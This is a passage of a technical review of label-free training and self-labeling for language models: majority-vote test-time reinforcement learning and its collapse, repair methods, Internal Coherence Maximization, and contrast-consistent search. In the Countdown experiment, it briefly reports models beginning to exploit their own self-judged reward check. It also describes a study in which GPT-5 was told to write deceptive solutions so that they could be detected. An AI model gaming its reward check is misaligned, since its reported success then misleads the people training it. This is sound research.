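Hwang and colleagues study single-letter answers, which are much simpler than long solutions, and leave free-form answers as an open question. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* provides less precise but more realistic evidence on free-form answers by tracking individual problems while three models train with TTRL. Across two mathematics benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first and then lost accuracy, while only 0.7% went from unsolved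 to solved. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it leaves out problems that a model sometimes solved before training and solved more reliably afterwards.

The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.8% with Qwen3-4B. Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the losses were not visible in the average. On the problems where accuracy fell or the answer stayed wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training.

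Many of these problems therefore began with a correct majority and lost it. Noise in the votes could explain some of the reversals, and the influence of other questions could explain more. When Hwang and colleagues trained sets of 64 questions together, the answer that initially led won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when questions didn't share updates.

### Rise and collapse

Lock-in concerns one question at a time, whereas collapse also lowers the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier example of label-free training that improved a model and then made it collapse.

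To study this pattern, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with reference answers. They tested both versions on three competition benchmarks, with 32 solutions per problem. At first the majority-vote version matched or beat the other. Later its majority-vote reward kept rising as its answers agreed with one another more often, but the share of correct rewards and the benchmark scores fell.

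The researchers then tested five label-free rewards, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and strength of the penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding responses for their probability tended to make them very short, while entropy rewards often led the model to pad its responses with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

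How long a model trains before collapsing depends largely on its ability before training. Among seven models, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 34 to 383 steps. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the collapse step to choose a model for such training, which takes less than a fifth of the generated tokens usually needed. Finding the collapse step as they define it requires reference answers to check which rewards were correct, although they say it doesn't.

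### When errors cancel and when they build up

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that the errors of majority votes largely cancel across a batch. The difference is partly that their run used fresh questions. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, they keep canceling from one batch to the next. But ten passes over the same questions, with the same wrong majorities, add the same error ten times, so it grows as fast as the useful signal.

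Repetition can explain why wrong answers become fixed on a small set of questions, but it does not explain collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of different sizes, each for 600 steps of 32 questions, and the smallest sets were the safest. The table compares these runs with the majority-vote run by Wilson and colleagues.

| Run | Questions | Average visits per question | Outcome |
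|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, first 20 steps | Up to 5,120 | About 1 | Better on new problems |
| He and colleagues | 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |
| He and colleagues | 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| He and colleagues | 128 | 150 | No collapse |
| He and colleagues | 32 | 600 | No collapse, nearly unanimous votes |

The model collapsed when trained on 16,384 questions, even though most of the training was on questions it had not seen before, but remained stable when trained on 32 questions that it saw 600 times each. He and colleagues repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 questions with three random seeds and got the same pattern. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value after training on 512.

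A simple explanation is that, under GRPO's formula, a question stops changing the model once all its rollouts agree, because their advantages are then zero. The rollouts soon agree on every question in a set of 32, but in a set of thousands they still disagree on some, so training continues and even a small error that many questions share has time to grow.

Wilson and colleagues found early signs of such an error. Besides the slight alignment of errors between steps, the gap between the majority-vote reward and the model's actual accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15. In the matching run with reference answers, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Their measurements stop long before where He and colleagues saw collapse, so the two results are compatible. Repeating the measurements in a run that collapses would show whether shared errors cause the collapse.

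Training on a small fixed set thus preserves the model's general ability but not its answers to the questions in the set. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majorities were wrong, and training on them still raised the model's score on AIME 2024. Since Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, this gain doesn't show that wrong majorities contain useful information. TTRL trains and tests on the same questions, so wrong answers that lock in directly lower the final score.

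### Repairs and the information they use

A program cannot detect a wrong majority from vote counts alone, so a fix can either skip questions with doubtful votes or use other information. The simplest source is whatever else the program can measure in the same rollouts.

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the second most common by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the rollouts and above-average entropy, since an answer that is both rare and uncertain is probably wrong. With 32 rollouts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 after SCRL and 16.8% after TTRL. With 64 rollouts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points, or about one problem on a test of 30.

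The penalties seem to matter more than the skipping. Removing them lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's score on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 1.2%, below its score before training. Removing the stricter rule for rewards instead lowered the score to 3.9%.

The success of a repair such as SCRL can also depend on how the program decides whether two answers are the same. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 2.1 to 4.0 points lower with SCRL than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to correct answers that differ in rounding or form. The program counts them separately, so the correct answer often misses the threshold and the model gets no positive reward.

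A second approach uses the history of the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes TTRL-Guard, which tracks how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. While the winner changes often, the method gives the question less weight and adds a small reward for other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If a contested question later settles on one answer, the method skips many of the updates for that question. The average score over four benchmarks was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with TTRL, depending on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the share of problems that lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method can slow down a wrong majority that emerges from a close vote, but when a wrong answer dominates from the start, its vote history looks much like that of a correct answer.

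Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give every answer a reward instead of choosing a winner. Suppose answer $a$ appears $n_a$ times and its rollouts have average token entropy $u_a$. Its basic reward is

$$\hat{p}_a = \frac{n_a/u_a}{\sum_b n_b/u_b}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Frequent answers and confident ones both earn more. The method also drops very rare answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(1 - s_a)(1 - u_a)$, where $s_a$ is the answer's share of the rollouts and $\alpha$ is at most 1. The bonus favors rare answers that the model wrote with confidence. On two small Qwen models, the method beat TTRL by an average of 2.6 and 2.0 points over five benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

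If two answers have the same entropy, the bonus narrows the difference between their rewards but cannot reverse it. A correct minority answer can receive a higher reward than a wrong majority answer only if the model is more confident in the correct one.

CoRE, the method that Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, propose, looks for support inside each group of matching answers. It connects two rollouts only if their final answers match, and the connection is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model was confident in both. An iterative procedure then shifts weight toward the rollouts with the strongest connections. It starts with equal weight on every rollout, so larger groups begin with an advantage. Let $n$ be the number of correct rollouts, $m > n$ the number behind one wrong answer, and $c$ and $c_w$ the strengths of the connections within the two groups. Leaving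 confidence aside, the correct group wins if

$$c > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_w$$

If eight rollouts are correct and 24 are wrong, the correct group needs connections about 3.3 times as strong as those in the wrong group. Similar wording alone will rarely produce such a difference. Confidence can make up the rest if it is clearly higher in the correct rollouts, but it also helps a wrong answer that the model is sure of. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. The extra 1.3 points are a small gain for a more complex procedure, although CoRE also reached majority voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

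All of these repairs rely on the model's own outputs and probabilities, so none can reliably detect a mistake that the model makes often and with confidence. Shen and colleagues add outside information by training a second model, the corrector, with reference answers to other problems. They train it mainly on examples where the majority was wrong or a minority was correct. The corrector then stays fixed while the original model trains on the unlabeled problems. For each problem, the corrector takes a solution with the most common answer, scores it from 0 to 9, and accepts the answer if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, the model gets no reward for that problem.

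On AMC problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a corrector based on Qwen3-4B raised the share of correct rewards from 74.8% to 89.2%, and the model's score from 56.1% to 59.4%. A corrector the same size as the model raised the score only to 57.1%, so much of the improvement may come from the larger corrector's knowledge. Training on labeled problems did help the corrector itself, reducing its rate of accepting wrong answers from 52.1% to 18.4% in one test.

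Tools can also supply outside information. Hwang and colleagues describe *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), in which tools verify the sampled attempts before the vote. A tool that calculates something independently of the model can expose a mistake that every rollout shares. Its usefulness depends on how much of a problem it can check. A program can redo the arithmetic in a solution, but it may not detect that the model misread the question.

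Most of these methods still need a unique answer. The table applies them to the earlier request for a root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, with 60% of rollouts ending in 2 and 40% in 3. Both answers are correct, and the table assumes the model is equally confident in both.

| Method | Reward for 2 | Reward for 3 | Needs a unique answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Skipping weak votes (Yan and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
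| Vote history (TTRL-Guard) | 1 | 0, or a small reward while the winner keeps changing | Yes, but less strictly |
| Whole distribution (Du and colleagues), before the bonus | 0.6 | 0.4 | In effect, yes |
| Support inside groups (Mehrish and Vascon) | Up to 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Trained corrector (Shen and colleagues) | 1 if accepted | 0 | Yes |
| Tool checks before a vote (Liao and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | Yes, because a vote follows |
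| Checking each distinct answer (Zhang and colleagues' MS-TTRL) | Positive | Positive, and larger | No |

The method by Du and colleagues seems to accept both roots, but GRPO still penalizes 3. Rollouts ending in 3 earn less than the average reward of 0.52, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.82 for 2 and −1.22 for 3, exactly the same as with a plain majority vote. Whenever a question has only two distinct rewards, the size of the gap between them cancels out, so giving the second answer a smaller reward has the same effect as giving it none.

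Checking each response individually avoids this problem because it can give all correct answers the same reward. He et al. tested such a reward on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers into an expression that equals a target. Several expressions can be correct, and checking one is much easier than finding it. They had the model judge its own solutions, so the check was not fully independent. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of these judgments dropped around step 200 as the models began to exploit the check, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. Both models solved more of the validation puzzles than after training with an entropy reward.

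## Searching for labels that support one another

In the Countdown experiment, the model judged each solution separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also has a model judge solutions, but it chooses the judgments on many solutions together. ICM takes a list of existing claims, such as "17 × 24 = 408" or a full solution to a word problem, and labels each one true or false. The model then trains on these labels to judge new claims.

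The method relies on a pretrained model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains correct solutions labeled true and wrong ones labeled false, the model will probably predict "true" for another correct solution with some confidence. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognizes, its predictions will be less certain. ICM searches for labels that lead to confident predictions, in the hope that those labels separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

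### The score and the search

Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Mutual predictability measures how well a model with fixed parameters $\theta$ predicts each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, the sum is about −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.77.

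A second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts the pairs of labels that break a consistency constraint, which is a rule that forbids certain combinations. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability and usually starts at 50.

A set of 2,560 claims has $2^{2560}$ possible labelings, far too many to try. ICM instead uses a search modeled on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse but does so less often as the search goes on:

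1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, label them at random, and repair any pairs that break the constraint.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. The search strongly favors unlabeled claims that are related to labeled ones, such as a second answer to the same problem.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the other labels.
4. If this label conflicts with another one, compare the permitted combinations for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
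5. Compute the change in score, $\Delta$. Keep the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive. Otherwise, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Lower the temperature $T$ and return to step 2.

Step 4 lets a correct new label overturn a wrong older one. Without this step, the search might reject the correct label only because it came later.

The temperature at step $n$ is $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$, with a minimum of 0.01. Suppose a new label has probability 0.9 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. With $\alpha = 50$, adding it lowers the score by about 5.3, because every new term in the sum is negative. The search would keep it 59% of the time at the start, but only about 5% of the time after 100 steps. The search therefore accepts later labels mostly when they make the existing labels easier to predict. When the search rejects too many labels, Wen and colleagues lower $\alpha$ to 20 or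 30.

### Where the unique answer enters

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues state the constraint as "two different answers cannot both be true". This assumes that each problem has at most one correct answer.

For example, one problem might be to compute 17 × 24, with proposed answers 408 and 398, and another to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, with proposed answers 2 and 3. The four claims that these answers are correct have 16 possible true-or-false labelings. The constraint forbids labeling both answers to a problem true, which leaves three labelings per problem and 3 × 3 = 9 in total, including the correct one.

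If the second problem asks for any root, 2 and 3 are both correct, and the constraint excludes the true labeling. The best remaining labelings have three of the four labels correct. The search would remove one of the correct labels even if a larger $\alpha$ outweighed the penalty for a forbidden pair, because step 4 considers only permitted combinations.

The nine labelings also include the one that labels every claim false. Wen and colleagues introduced the constraint to exclude degenerate solutions, in which all claims get the same label, but this version excludes only the all-true one. The all-false labeling could even score highest. After many claims labeled false, a model might assign a probability of 0.99 to the next label being false, which would give a set of 100 claims a mutual predictability of about −1. A fully correct labeling in which each label has probability 0.8 would score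 about −22.

The search probably avoids labeling every solution false because it starts from eight random labels, which are all the same less than 1% of the time. When the prompt contains both true and false labels, the model tends to label an obviously correct solution true. To reach the all-false labeling, the search would have to change true labels to which the model gives high probability, and the first few changes would make the remaining labels harder to predict. If this explanation is right, ICM works partly because its search does not find the highest-scoring labeling.

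### Several true answers in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA questions can have several true answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote sets of true and false reference answers for each of the 817 questions. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so even "No comment" qualifies. Many of the reference answers are paraphrases of each other, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, and a good sameness test could group those together. But some questions have true answers that differ in meaning. One example in the ICM paper asks for some cities that get less rainfall than Boston and proposes San Francisco and Los Angeles, but Phoenix and Denver would also be correct.

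The experiments apparently avoided this problem by using the reference labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who compared ICM with simpler methods, report that ICM's constraint for TruthfulQA requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if their reference labels match and opposite labels if they don't. For a question with three true and three false answers, this reduces the 64 possible labelings to two, the correct one and its exact reverse.

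The rule allows several true answers, but it also leaks information. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that knows London is a capital can reject that answer, and the rule then makes it reject Saint Petersburg too, whatever it knows about that city. ICM's results on TruthfulQA are therefore not fully label-free.

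### A constraint that needs only an ordering

For comparisons between two responses, the constraint is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The constraint requires one response to be better than the other, but neither has to be the only acceptable one. It could apply to two translations of a paragraph, even though hundreds of others would also be good. It fails for ties, and because it covers only two responses at a time, it would allow a model to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

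As worded, the rule still allows both claims to be false. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a version that requires exactly one of them to be true, which rules out giving every claim the same label. The table applies each kind of rule to the two mathematics problems.

| Rule | Labelings left | All-false labeling | True labeling if the second problem asks for the larger root | True labeling if it asks for any root |
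|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two different answers cannot both be true | 9 | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Exactly one of two claims is true | 4 | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Answers follow the grouping of the reference labels | 4 | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |

The last rule allows the true labeling in both cases, but it can do so only because someone has already sorted the answers.

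### Results on GSM8K

Wen and colleagues used language models to generate several solutions to each GSM8K word problem. They then used ICM with Llama 3.1 8B to label 2,560 of these solutions, fine-tuned the same model on the labels, and tested it on 2,971 other solutions. The table compares the results with those from other sources of labels and from contrast-consistent search, an earlier label-free method that uses a model's internal activations.

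| Method | Accuracy at judging solutions (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ICM labels | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's majority labels | 75.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0 |
| Llama without examples or training | About 48 |

ICM thus achieved about 96% of the improvement that correct labels brought. These scores measure how well the model judges solutions, not how well it solves problems. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the test set has one right and one wrong solution for each question, so random guessing would score 50%. They also found that the prompts in the ICM experiments ended in a stray space, which makes Llama expect a number instead of a word. Part of the improvement over 48% may come from overcoming this formatting problem.

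Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well. They randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was only as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. This is probably because ICM's mistakes fall on claims the model would misjudge anyway, while random flips also mislabel easy claims and so obscure what the labels mean.

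In the gradient experiments by Wilson and colleagues, random errors did less damage than systematic ones, which seems to contradict this. But their systematic errors depended on response length, which has little to do with correctness, whereas ICM's errors fit the model's own concept of correctness. Random errors are also less likely to cancel out among the examples in a prompt than across a large training batch.

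In another test, using TruthfulQA and the 8B model, Wen and colleagues started the search with random labels, correct labels or labels that were all wrong. Random and correct labels led to similar average accuracy, while all-wrong labels caused a moderate drop. The search can recover from wrong labels because it revisits them. But swapping every label would preserve the pattern in the data, so that pattern alone can't distinguish the correct labels from their exact reverse. The words "true" and "false" make the correct version more likely, since a pretrained model already associates them with correct and incorrect claims.

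Removing the constraint made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, and the search rarely gave every claim the same label. Removing it also removed the leaked information, so the leak can't explain most of ICM's success there. On Alpaca, a dataset of preferences between responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the constraint prevented it. Perhaps judging which of two responses is better is harder for the model, so the balance of labels in the prompt influences it more than the responses do. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the constraint mainly prevents collapse.

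### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is older than ICM and makes a weaker assumption about the task. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to find knowledge in a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The method was meant to work even when the model's written answers were false.

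CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", one statement answers yes and the other no. The method records the hidden state for each statement and subtracts the average hidden state of all the yes statements or all the no statements. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A small linear classifier, called a probe, then converts the two hidden states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the yes and no statements are true. Training minimizes

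$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term expresses that a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. By itself, it would accept 0.5 for every statement, so the second term rewards a probe that confidently rejects one of the two.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
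| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can divide the statements into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires reference answers. They also described how the choice could in principle be made without labels, using statements joined by "and".

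This loss does not require a unique answer. For the quadratic equation, one can ask separately whether 2 is a root and whether 3 is a root, and CCS can answer yes to both. It needs each question to have a definite yes-or-no answer, but it does not constrain how the answers to different questions relate.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias toward one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

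The weaker assumption also makes it easier for the probe to find a feature other than truth. Any feature present in only one statement of a pair can produce a low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most salient such feature once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed. If every prompt mentioned a student's opinion, for example, the probe might learn to detect which statement agrees with the student.

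Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the solution to this problem. ICM's ten-point lead over CCS on GSM8K seems to support them, especially since they used reference answers to choose the best layer and direction for CCS. But fine-tuning may account for much of the lead. CCS only trains a probe on a fixed model, while ICM's labels were used to fine-tune the whole model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe with an objective based on mutual predictability, it did about as well as CCS on several datasets.

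### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM are necessary. They built simpler methods from four of its ingredients, leaving out any direct optimization of mutual predictability:

- Random examples: the prompt contains a few claims with random labels.
- Bootstrapping: the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next.
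- Confident examples: only the most confident predictions carry over to the next round.
- Consistency: the program corrects predictions that break the constraint.

Even random labels helped, because the examples still show the model what kind of task it faces and how to respond. Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones. Combining bootstrapping with consistency closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap when the model was fine-tuned instead of prompted.

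On GSM8K, the model first labeled solutions without any examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on these labels, corrected only for consistency, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The correction uses a truth score for each solution, which is positive if the model favors "true". If the highest score for a problem is positive, the correction labels the solution with that score and all others with the same numerical answer true, and the rest false. If no score is positive, it labels them all false.

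Suppose the model gives the solution ending in 408 a score of 1.5 and the one ending in 398 a score of 0.5. Both scores are high enough for a label of true, but the correction keeps only 408 as true. A model that labels too many solutions true can therefore still produce good labels after the correction, as long as it ranks a correct solution first. The correction makes much stronger use of the unique answer than counting forbidden pairs does, and it fails when a problem has several correct answers. If the two roots of the quadratic score 1.5 and 1.4, the program labels the second one false even though the model scored it correctly as true.

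The reference labels for GSM8K depend on the intermediate steps as well as the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning should be labeled false. The correction can't separate it from a sound solution, because it gives the same label to every solution with the same number.

These results suggest that the constraint matters more than Wen and colleagues think, though the two accounts are compatible. Bootstrapping chooses each label based on earlier ones, so it tends to increase mutual predictability without measuring it. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant using a larger-scale version of ICM, which is similar to consistent bootstrapping. It labels all the claims, fine-tunes a model on some of them, relabels the rest, and resolves each conflict in favor of the most confident label.

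The full search is slow because ICM has to predict every other label again to check one label. Labeling 256 claims takes at least 33,000 runs of the model. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label a set that size, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' shorter account of ICM, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, also lists long inputs as a limitation, because the method needs many examples in the prompt.

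Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's published results using its official code and original settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Without reference answers, a user would not know when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues did not report trying to reproduce the 77.0% figure on GSM8K. Wen and colleagues say that one member of their team independently replicated the findings with different code and a different model.

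The advantage of correct labels may also grow with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from roughly 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten percentage points. Most of the simpler label-free methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. A model can learn something new from a larger training set, whereas a small one mainly brings out what it already knows. The team did not test ICM at this scale.

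### Why coherence can act as supervision

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain the success of such methods by the information that a model absorbs in pretraining. Their central quantity is the coherence of a set of answers, with one answer $a_n$ for each question:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Each answer depends only on the ones before it. If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, the order makes no difference and $\chi$ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Encoding the answers with the model's predictions then takes about $-\chi$ bits, so a coherent set has a short description.

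The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In an example from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations accounts for 17.5% of people. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more common (35%) than mayonnaise, but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination. Its coherence is −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

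ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. Suppose only 1% of people chose mayonnaise for both, and nobody chose it for just one. Each choice of mayonnaise would then predict the other perfectly, so the pair would get the maximum score of 0. Mustard and ketchup would predict each other with probability 0.5 and score −2 in base-2 logarithms. Coherence would instead be higher for mustard and ketchup, at −2.01 against −6.64 for mayonnaise. Mutual predictability can therefore be higher for an unlikely set of answers if they support each other. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree when there are many weakly related questions, because a large part of the set then predicts an answer about as well as the whole set does.

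The paper's main theorem treats coherence as a form of regularization, meaning a penalty that stops a model from merely fitting its training examples. With $N$ labeled examples, the procedure chooses the set of answers that maximizes

$$\text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \mathcal{P} + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability of the set under some prior distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The theorem shows that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the data. A pretrained language model is the best approximation available in practice.

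This guarantee is weak, as Qiu and colleagues stress. A method that maximizes a lower bound for the worst case may still perform worse than others in typical cases, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties. The number of labels needed can also be very large. If the correct answers take 100 bits to describe, a related bound in the paper guarantees 90% accuracy, with a 5% risk of failure, only when there are about 41,000 labeled examples.

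ICM uses no new labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining has already supplied the labels and that maximizing coherence under a pretrained model can have the same effect as the penalized procedure. They support this with a heuristic argument.

The theory also assumes a unique answer when it defines accuracy as the probability that the chosen answer equals the reference answer. If the reference answer to the quadratic is 2, 3 counts as an error. The definition allows the reference answer to vary at random, but if it is 2 half the time and 3 the other half, no fixed answer can be more than 50% accurate, even though 2 and 3 are both correct.

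A set of false answers can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most such sets improbable, and that the truth needs to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. That condition seems too weak for a label-free search for the most coherent set, which returns the truth only if the truth is more coherent than every alternative. Similarly, a vote over many rollouts is right only if the correct answer is more common than each wrong one. If a model has learned several misconceptions that fit together, they could form the most coherent set.

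In one of the paper's small experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. When Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, read each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But reading a group's solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more, so the relations between solutions contained information that was absent from the individual scores. GPT-5 was told to deceive, and naturally occurring mistakes may be harder to detect.

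Another experiment used coherence to improve the answers of a Llama model with one billion parameters on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. The model repeatedly re-answered some of the problems, using its current answers to others as examples. Over 40 rounds, accuracy averaged across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems outside the set, it rose from about 30% to 40%. Drawing new answers only from the latest examples sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow range of responses, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original prompt. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires reference answers.

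## Coherent labels on preferences and value questions

ICM can also label preferences, even when there may be no single right answer. Wen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user's request. For example, reasonable people could prefer either response to a request for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. The first is a message that the puzzle is attached, and the second describes a 9 × 9 grid and how to begin filling it in.

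### Better than human labels, by one measure

After fine-tuning on ICM's labels for about 2,000 such claims, Llama 3.1 70B chose the preferred response 68.0% of the time. Fine-tuning on human labels gave 65.5%, and on GPT-4o's labels 65.2%. The table compares this result with three tasks that have correct answers. In the blog task, the model has to tell which of two posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

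| Task | What the test labels record | ICM labels (%) | Comparison labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whether a solution is correct | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Blog authors | Which post a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | Which response most of four people preferred | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's opinion per example) |

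Alpaca is the only task on which ICM beat the comparison, and the only one on which the training labels were worse than the test labels. The test labels are a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. If three-quarters of people prefer response A, a single annotator will choose B 25% of the time, but three or more of four annotators will do so only about 5% of the time. To win, ICM's labels only had to be closer to average opinion than one person's labels are, and a model trained on text by millions of people may be good at predicting average opinion.

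Alpaca is also an easy test. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a single example with a random label in the prompt and came within one percentage point of a prompt full of correctly labeled examples. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, corrected so that exactly one claim in each pair was labeled true, almost matched fine-tuning on the dataset's own labels. So the pretrained model already had a usable concept of a helpful response that was easy to elicit. The result is weaker evidence about whether the search for coherent labels was necessary.

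### An assistant trained on unsupervised preferences

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on a commercial scale. Using the larger-scale variant of ICM, they had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label claims of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" for 5,000 pairs of responses. They fine-tuned the model on these labels to produce a reward model, and trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and general instructions.

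The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also reached a given score on chat prompts about 2.5 times as fast.

This is evidence against the idea that label-free methods work only in mathematics. If ICM succeeded because questions had unique answers, it should have done best in mathematics, but that was one of the two subjects where it did worse than human labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code, where an annotator can establish which response is right. On chat, annotators have to rely on judgment, and the model's judgment seems to have been at least as useful as theirs. A comparison between ICM and human labels therefore depends partly on the quality of the human labels.

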